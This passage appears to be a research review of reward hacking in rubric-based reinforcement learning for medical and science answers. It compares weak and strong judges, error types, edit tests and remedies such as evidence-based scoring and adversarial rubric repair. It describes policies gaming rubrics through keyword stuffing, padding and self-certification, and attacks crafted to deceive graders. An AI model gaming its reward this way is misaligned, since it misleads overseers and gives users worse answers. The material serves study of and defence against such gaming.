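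In another case from the same study, the response ran for 2,165 characters before it mentioned calling 911. The trained policy's responses averaged 11,700 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Even with a strong judge, medical responses in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Keyword stuffing means using a criterion's key terms without doing what it requires. It is hard to spot in a response because a good answer uses the same terms. One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, including 7 points for describing whiplash or neck muscle strain as common injuries after a collision. A response could probably earn those 7 points by including whiplash in a list of possible causes,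 without helping the user tell it from something worse. Listing concrete, urgent warning signs earns only slightly more, at 10 points.

The share of criteria met does not measure how often models game a rubric this way. In the experiment on disclaimers, that share also rose from 28 to 46 per cent for criteria that ask for a list of items, such as three symptoms of a disease. Some of that rise may be real improvement. Testing whether a bare name is enough to earn credit requires adding the name to a response and changing nothing else.

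### What the reward pays for before any training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of this kind. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and recalculated the additive reward. Because the test involved no training, it shows which edits raise the reward, whether or not a policy learns to exploit them.

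| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase is a control that changes the wording but not the content, so differences of about a point mean little. Naming an item without explaining it raises the score by much more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points. Medical rubrics in this study have roughly 30 criteria. If the criteria were weighted equally, each would be worth a little over 3 points, and one unexplained name would earn about as much as two criteria.

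Naming only the topic earned nothing. For the car accident, a response could gain credit by adding "whiplash" but not by adding a remark about injuries after collisions. The judge required a term specific enough to match a criterion, but not the analysis that should have come with it. A policy trained on this reward would therefore benefit from mentioning as many particular conditions, drugs and tests as it can.

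Topic words can earn no credit on average and still earn some on the occasional criterion where the judge is lenient. The edit test result and an apparently conflicting finding in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* can therefore both be true. That paper found that 21 per cent of the credits a training judge gave wrongly went to text that matched only the broad topic of a criterion. This figure is a share of the judge's errors, collected while training was already pushing the policy towards whatever the judge accepted, whereas the edit test measures the average effect on ordinary answers.

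Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by less than a point, about as much as the control edit raised it. If the effects of separate edits add up, an answer that drops the most important advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points. Response B in the chest-pain example has the same problem, but here the reward comes from a real judge and a real training set. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion deducted points for it, and adding a negative criterion could change that.

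The largest figure in the table is the hardest to interpret. If no criterion covered the added material, a judge applying the rubric strictly should have given it no credit. Perhaps the additions met criteria they weren't aimed at, or perhaps the judge gave extra credit for a fuller answer. The test does not show which. Either way, padding raises the reward and makes answers worse for the reader. After this edit, the share of answers that passed a separate check for unhelpful or repeated material fell by 25 points.

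The test has two limits. The researchers modelled their edits on the behaviour of trained policies, so the results explain habits already observed better than they predict new ones. The effect of naming an item on the reward also depends on what the criteria ask for. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

### Which of these routes are new

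Most of the habits described here are less new than Shan and Shao imply when they call the exploitation of rubrics a novel form of reward hacking.

A model games a pass/fail reward by passing the check without doing the task. For example, a program can recognise the inputs in a test suite and return stored answers, or a restaurant review can be stuffed with the word "delicious" until it passes a keyword count. Such tricks earn no reward until they pass the whole check. An additive rubric, by contrast, gives credit in small amounts, so a single extra sentence can raise the reward, and training can lengthen responses little by little.

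Self-certification only works on a judge that reads the response and can be persuaded by it. It would be useless against a test suite, whose results don't depend on what a program's comments claim. It can occur even when rubric items aren't rewarded separately, since He and colleagues saw it with an all-or-nothing reward. It might occur with any model acting as judge, with or without a rubric.

Reward models have long had similar weaknesses. Policies trained on them can raise their scores by writing longer responses or flattering the user. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares the over-optimisation of reward models with rubric training, where policies exploit the judge's biases or satisfy the letter of the rubric at the expense of overall quality. Adding disclaimers and formatting is an older exploit that also works on reward models. The annotators who favoured responses with a US suicide hotline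 number could have trained a reward model to favour that addition, much as a rubric with an explicit criterion about consulting a doctor now rewards that advice.

The edit test suggests that models padded their answers because the additive reward rewarded content that resembled a criterion, not because of the old bias towards length. Naming the topic and adding a needless test both make an answer longer, but neither raised the reward.

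Policies still pad their responses when the criteria are not scored separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on the same criteria with holistic aggregation, where the judge gives a single score. Their responses averaged 10,700 characters, only about a tenth shorter than with the additive reward. Naming an item added 7.3 points when the criteria were scored separately but 1.4 points with holistic aggregation, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

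When a rubric scores items separately, a model can make up for missing the main point by collecting points for minor content. A pass/fail check gives no partial credit, so it doesn't allow this. A reward model may overrate an answer that leaves out calling an ambulance, but it doesn't add a fixed number of points for each other thing the answer mentions.

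## The view that the judge is at fault

The simplest explanation for gaming is that the judge makes mistakes. On this view, the criteria describe a good response well enough, but the training judge credits responses that do not meet them, and training makes such responses more common. A better judge would then solve most of the problem without changes to the rubrics or the scoring formula.

### A weak judge and a strong one

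The best evidence for this view is in the first half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers at Scale AI published in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They did each run twice, changing only the judge. Their reference judge was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

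To choose the training judges, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's responses and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority verdict. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the strong one. The percentages below are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: agrees with panel | Medicine: wrongly credits | Science: agrees with panel | Science: wrongly credits |
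|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

Both judges err mostly by giving credit too freely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found the same tendency in most model judges. Programs that compare answers usually err the other way, by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format.

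The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so there were few correct credits, and even an error rate of 10.3 per cent made a large share of all credits wrong. By a rough calculation, about a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave in medicine were wrong before training began, compared with just under a fifth for GPT-OSS-120B.

### The exploitation rate

To find out whether training makes this worse, the researchers looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

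exploitation rate = Σⱼ wⱼ nⱼ uⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ nⱼ

Here nⱼ is 1 if the credit for criterion j is new, and uⱼ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts.

For example, a judge using the chest-pain rubric might credit a response only for the warning against driving at one check. At the next, it also credits the call to emergency services (weight 4), the advice for the dispatcher (2) and the risk factors (1), which adds 7 in weight. All three panel members reject the credit for the emergency call, because the response only mentions that hospitals treat chest pain. Only two reject the credit for the dispatcher advice, so it stands, because a rejection must be unanimous to count. The exploitation rate is 4/7, or 57 per cent.

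Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. In medicine under the weak judge, the rate rose in the same way for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The strong judge's rate in medicine is about what its ordinary mistakes would produce without any gaming. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of gaming, but it has another possible cause. As a policy runs out of criteria it can actually meet, wrong credits make up a larger share of what is left, even if their number stays the same. Either way, the reward had stopped measuring progress. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-judge policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training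 judge's score kept rising.

Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader. The weak-judge policy rose from 21.4 per cent to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The strong-judge policy reached 31.9 per cent at step 350 and ended at 31.6. Even the weak-judge policy therefore ended well above its starting point, but because of the judge's errors it lost about a fifth of its best gain and missed some further improvement that the strong judge made possible.

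The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so some of its remaining "errors" may be cases where the panel was wrong.

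### Three kinds of mistake

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three types. One of the paper's sample criteria can illustrate all three. It requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

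- **Part of a compound criterion accepted (36.0 per cent).** The response gives the difference in volume but never mentions the dilution.
- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6 per cent).** The response says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4 per cent).** The response says that pregnancy changes the blood, which is the right topic but not the required claim.

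GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. This suggests that the weaker judge has no peculiar blind spot that replacing it would remove. A stronger judge makes the same types of error less often, and a policy can still earn reward from the same habits. The researchers conclude that the errors come from the task of grading against a rubric and not from a particular model. The evidence is indirect, since one pair of models labelled every case and may have imposed its own categories on both judges' errors.

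The largest type also suggests that the criteria are partly at fault. A criterion with two requirements is not atomic, and splitting it would let the judge mark one as met and the other as not met. The grading prompt already told the judge to return "met" only if every part of a criterion was met, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to fix this.

### Credit for content that is not there

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied the most extreme version of this error, which they call vacuous credit, where the response omits the required content altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

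One experiment tested how far credit depends on content, using 1,000 responses from training in which the judge had credited a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways, once removing all the content needed to meet the criterion while keeping the generic statements, and once doing the reverse. The judges then graded both versions.

| Judge | Credits kept after removing required content | Credits kept after removing generic statements |
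|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that responded only to the required content would have withdrawn almost all of the credits in the first column. The second column shows that these edits rarely changed a verdict for other reasons. GPT-5.4-mini, the newer model, did better but still gave credit for missing content in more than two-thirds of cases.

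The test probably understates how much the judges generally rely on content. Some of the original credits must have been wrong, so in those cases there was no relevant content to remove. Selecting criteria that a judge had credited also favours those it grades leniently. This may be why generic text received so much credit in this test, while adding topic words to ordinary answers gained none in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

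Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with each judge. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

### How one wrong credit changes an update

GRPO computes each response's advantage relative to its group, so wrongly crediting one response changes the advantages of all of them. In the chest-pain example, response D lists risk factors and later follow-up but says nothing about an ambulance or driving. Suppose it also mentions that chest pain can be an emergency, and the judge wrongly credits it with telling the user to call emergency services. That error adds 4 of the 10 points to D's score.

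| Response | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.90 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.90 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.4 | −1.73 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.51 | 0.6 | +0.58 |

The group's mean rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and its standard deviation falls from 0.166 to 0.087. Training now reinforces D, the worst response, as much as A. Although the judge graded C correctly, training also strongly discourages it, and C only tells the user to call emergency services.

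A single error like this does little damage if errors fall at random. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the judge credits a criterion the response does not meet, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects one the response does meet. If both are the same for every response, and c is the correct verdict, the expected verdict is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) c

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the first term. This leaves the correct signal multiplied by a factor, which would be 0.7 if the error rates were 20 and 10 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, but the direction of learning stays the same as long as the factor is positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

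The argument fails when ρ⁺ depends on something the policy can control. In one experiment in the survey, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. This makes vacuous credit dangerous, because a policy can easily write a generic sentence on the right topic.

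### Stronger judges and their cost

The obvious remedy is a stronger judge, and the Scale AI runs support it. The usual objection is cost. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading 1,000 HealthBench responses costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B. At those rates, grading the 96,000 responses in a fairly small training run would cost nearly $13,000 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Opus graded one criterion per call and Gemma up to three, but most of the difference comes from the price per token.

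A cheap judge can be accurate. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the Scale AI panel on 90.4 per cent of medical verdicts and 90.8 per cent of science verdicts, far more often than GPT-4o-mini. But agreement on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to which judge trains the best policy. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with twelve judges and had three frontier models grade the results. The table shows some of the scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hard conversations. Agreement is an F1 score, where 1 means the judge always matched the frontier models.

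| Training judge | Agreement with frontier judges | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | – | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 32% |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21% |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement score as judges, yet training with one of them more than doubled the policy's score, while training with the other halved it. The researchers could not explain the drop. Very poor judges did clear harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's responses shrank to about one token.

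These results conflict with Scale AI's less than the title suggests. In both studies, most mediocre judges still improved the policy. Plesner and colleagues stopped their HealthBench runs after about 100 steps, whereas Scale AI's weak-judge policy peaked on HealthBench at step 200, so the shorter runs may have ended before any decline began. Plesner and colleagues also did not test for reward hacking, and they did not do controlled repeats of each run, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. Their work is good evidence against paying for a frontier judge by default, but it provides little evidence about how long a cheap judge stays reliable during training.

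Developers can also test before training whether a judge's verdicts depend on a response's content. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a routine in which the person who writes a criterion grades a response by hand and confirms that the judge agrees. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, the criterion was that a poem avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the writer defined alliteration more precisely. The routine resembles Fan and Yoon's deletion test, applied to each criterion in advance, but it cannot cover habits that a policy picks up later.

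### Making the judge look for evidence

Fan and Yoon's own remedy is to ask the judge three questions about each criterion instead of one. It scores satisfaction (whether the response meets the requirement), coverage (whether the required information or action is present) and support (whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the credit is the lowest of the three:

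credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent example, a judge might still give 1 for satisfaction, but if it gives 0 for coverage because the response never asks for a location, the credit is 0. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study would score well on coverage but poorly on satisfaction, so it would also lose credit. The rule makes grading stricter, since one mistaken low score is enough to deny deserved credit. It also works only if the judge gets at least one of the three scores right, and the same model gives all three in a single call.

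MetaRubric combines this rule with several other changes. Between stages of training, it rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps missing. It also adds a reward that doesn't depend on the judge, for which a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response. Across three policies, the full method was 6.0 to 20.4 points more accurate than GRPO with a fixed rubric and judge on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers. It also scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard conversations.

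The evidence rule accounts for only part of this. Removing it, along with a related cap on unsupported claims, lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. In some cases, changing the training algorithm helped about as much as the whole method. With Dr. GRPO, the same policy scored 13.3 per cent on HealthBench, slightly above the 13.0 it scored with MetaRubric, while ordinary GRPO reached 10.6. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences are uncertain.

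### Replacing verdicts with programs

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a judge wherever a program can decide whether a criterion is met. The method, RLR³, comes from Huawei and trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a number, a time or the position of an object, a language model only copies that value out of the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model still judges criteria that need interpretation.

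The method also limits the grading model's inputs. The model that extracts a value from the response never receives the correct value, because it might copy that instead. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because either could work out the answer from it and credit a response that never gave one.

The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 faulty responses. The table shows how often the grader wrongly credited two of the four types: responses that discuss a problem without giving a final answer, and responses written to deceive the grader, for instance with invented technical terms.

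| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit: no final answer | Wrong credit: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No programs | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct value visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |

The four methods are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would give no reason to prefer one. The differences appear only on the faulty responses, which a policy might learn to produce. Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18 per cent of the deceptive responses.

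Training the grader made a bigger difference than any of these precautions. It raised the share of criteria the model graded correctly from 71.7 to 95.0 per cent, though part of that gain came from learning to use the required format.

Yu and colleagues also compared RLR³ directly with a pass/fail reward, which most studies of rubrics don't do. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training, and RLR³ beat the pass/fail reward by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks. RLR³ also changes how the scores are combined, so the programs may not account for all of the gain.

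This remedy suits tasks where many criteria concern definite values. Programs could check 61 per cent of the criteria in the grader's training data. A judge would still have to grade explanations, such as the one the bicarbonate question calls for.

### What a perfect judge would leave unsolved

The main reply to this view is that even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. In the stent example, it would deny the location credit to the response that never asks where the patient lives. But if no criterion requires a check-up schedule, a response could earn that credit by asking and lose nothing for leaving the patient's main question unanswered.

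*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that this problem occurs in practice. Its rubric-free comparisons favoured the untrained model even when the strong judge had given the rewards. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the panel's members preferred the trained model when they graded with the rubric.

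## The view that the criteria are at fault

People can list what a good response should contain, but not every way it might go wrong. On this view, rubrics therefore reward extra content and barely penalise errors, so training produces longer responses with more mistakes.

The chest-pain rubric has this weakness. All five of its criteria are presence criteria, even the one about driving, which a response meets by containing a warning. Suppose response A also told the user that chest pain is harmless if it fades with rest. That is false and dangerous, but A would still score 0.6, because no criterion requires the absence of false reassurance.

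### The same judges with and without the rubric

The second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests for this effect in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three frontier models compared the trained and untrained models' responses to 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, there were 304 on which the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

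The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
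| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges' instructions probably enlarged these differences. Judges had to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also had to base the correctness rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A response nearly three times as long, like those of the trained model, would therefore get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims were false. The drop in correctness does not mean that the model's error rate rose, though a patient is still worse off with four false statements than with two.

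Judge quality mattered here too. Policies trained with the weak judge lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with the strong judge lost about 1 point and 0.31 points. Using the strong judge therefore eliminated more than half of the loss without any change to the criteria.

### What the criteria reward

To explain the remaining loss, the researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent.

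| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The policy improved almost twice as much at mentioning topics as at making the specific claims that carry half the weight.

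These rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion accounts for about 4 per cent of the reward. All the criteria that require accuracy together account for 3.6 per cent. A response full of errors therefore loses about as much, on average, as one that omits a single fact. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" also gets one verdict for the whole response, so errors after the first do not reduce the reward further. The untrained model already failed such criteria almost two-thirds of the time, so adding doubtful claims to many of its responses would have brought no further penalty.

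The researchers then followed individual prompts through training. When a response met more presence criteria than earlier responses to the same prompt, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so false claims increased mainly because the model said more. Meeting more absence criteria was associated with slightly fewer false claims and was unrelated to length.

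The researchers acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. Training changed many features of the responses at once, and they did not compare the effects of training the same policy with more or fewer absence criteria. They list that experiment as a next step.

HealthBench offers a partial comparison, because absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of its weight and presence criteria 76.1 per cent. Verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 per cent of the HealthBench prompts that produced a clear winner, compared with 27.8 per cent on the original prompts. This fits the view that penalties bring a rubric closer to overall quality. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and its responses there grew only 1.7 times longer, so the judges also had less padding to disagree about.

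### Why errors among the top responses matter most

A rubric with few penalties can still separate a poor response from a decent one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed mathematically why that is not enough. They assume that the true quality of the untrained model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward has the same spread, but it may give high scores to the wrong responses. Let q(u) be the true quality of a response whose reward is u, and let β be the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. After training has fully optimised the reward, the average true quality is

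∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The exponential term gives far more weight to responses with high rewards. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of rewards gets 63 per cent of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1 per cent. A reward that ranks every response correctly then raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Reversing the ranking within the worse half lowers that average only to 0.898, while reversing it within the better half lowers it to about 0.60. The policy moves equally far from the original model in all three cases.

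In the formula, u is the reward, not the true quality. The outcome depends on how good the highest-scoring responses really are, including bad ones that the rubric overrates, such as a padded answer that meets nearly every criterion. The model is idealised because it assumes that equally good responses always get equal rewards, which is not true if one of them is padded. It still explains why a rubric can look accurate on ordinary responses but fail in training, where the policy produces more and more of whatever scores highest.

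### Criteria that separate excellent responses from good ones

Two strong responses often meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore based new criteria on the differences between such responses. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A pool of responses from stronger models is scored with this rubric, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two responses tied until a new criterion required the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

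The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health prompts with different versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
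| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

The win rates are somewhat biased towards the method, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and chose the winners. The researchers used one model for both tasks so that a mismatch between two models' preferences would not obscure the effect of refinement. Even so, the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong responses apart. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9 per cent of pairs written by Qwen3-8B, up from 40.3 per cent for the unrefined rubrics, with ties counted as failures.

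Refinement also did little to correct the shortage of penalties. Only 6.6 per cent of the changes introduced a penalty or prohibition, while 16.7 per cent required the response to state something explicitly. The instructions for writing the initial rubric may be partly responsible. They call for narrow criteria that a judge can check without looking anything up, and give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a criterion that is too vague. Narrow criteria make verdicts more reliable, but the instructions discourage broad criteria, which are the only kind that cover errors nobody has thought of.

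### Penalties for known tricks

A more direct remedy is to add absence criteria by hand. Alongside their criterion against self-evaluation, He and colleagues added one to every rubric requiring that the last sentence not be cut off. When they removed both, the self-praise and overlong responses returned. Their scoring was all-or-nothing, so a response that failed either criterion received no reward. In an additive rubric with 26 equal criteria, failing one would reduce the reward by less than 4 per cent of the maximum.

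Penalties seem to work better against faults that someone has actually observed. Gunjal and colleagues included guessed pitfalls in their rubrics, and these made no difference to the trained policy. By contrast, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* penalised needless high-risk tests, which its additive reward had ignored. It grouped the criteria and gave each group a description of a fault that would cancel the group's credit. Recommending such a test then lowered the reward by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 points when the criteria were only grouped.

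If a task has a known answer, a developer can penalise errors without listing them in the rubric. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, gives rubric credit only to responses whose final answer is correct. When the researchers also gave rubric credit to responses with wrong answers, the policy drifted towards listing plausible names from the documents, and its average benchmark score was 57.1 instead of 59.0. Medical advice rarely has a final answer to check.

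### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also search for a rubric's gaps before a policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses one model to write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. In its simplest example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and that it makes the response substantially worse. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses credit and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

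The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, where one response in each pair is known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better response the higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half. The figure was 74.0 per cent for the method of Zhang and colleagues and 77.1 per cent for the attacks. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

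The attacking model needed to write out the flawed response. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent, and on difficult chat questions it was lower than with no repairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that criteria against unconfirmed flaws can penalise valid responses, which could also help explain why the guessed pitfalls were so ineffective.

The gains in training were smaller. The researchers trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters and compared five ways of writing rubrics, and theirs came first on 13 of 15 measures. For the largest policy, the method of Zhang and colleagues won slightly more comparisons on two benchmarks, but the repaired rubrics did better once the scores were corrected for length or style, which suggests that they led to less padding. The researchers did not check whether the policies would decline in a longer run, when gaming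 usually becomes visible.

### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

Besides omitting penalties, a rubric can require something false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. An honest response explains that the documents don't provide enough evidence to calculate this probability. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the mistaken reasoning that without trials there is no chance of an effect. It gave another 30 for stating a single figure without hedging. A response written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while the honest one scored 36.

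The researchers repeated this with rubrics from eleven models. An attacking model read each rubric and wrote a response intended to score as high as possible on it, and another model checked the response against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. An attack succeeded if the response made a prohibited claim and scored at least as high as the honest response. Between 8 and 26 per cent of attacks succeeded on the main set of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, between 36 and 98 per cent succeeded.

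All 45 attacks failed against rubrics built from the lists of prohibited claims, which suggests that better criteria can solve the problem when someone knows the likely errors in advance. The result is partly circular, because the checking model used the same lists. Telling the rubric-writing models to reward faithful use of evidence helped less. It lowered the attacks' success rate from 36 to 22 per cent for the best model and from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

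These rates are uncertain. With the same 45 rubrics and responses, Qin and colleagues got success rates of 33, 67 or 76 per cent depending on which model did the checking. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training cannot do. In a small test without an attacker, an ordinary model wrote five responses to each of 18 tasks. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest response, the generated rubric gave the top score to an honest one. This shows that the rubrics work on ordinary responses, but they might still fail in training, because hundreds of training steps apply far more pressure than choosing the best of five responses.

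### Faults that nobody has listed

The usual objection to negative criteria is that they take effort to write and cover only faults that someone has already seen. *Rubric Dropout* gives the effort as a reason to leave rubrics as written. The effort is trivial for He and colleagues, who reuse the same two criteria on every prompt. The method of Yang and colleagues takes more work, since each rubric needs several rounds of model calls, and it can write a judge's mistakes into the criteria.

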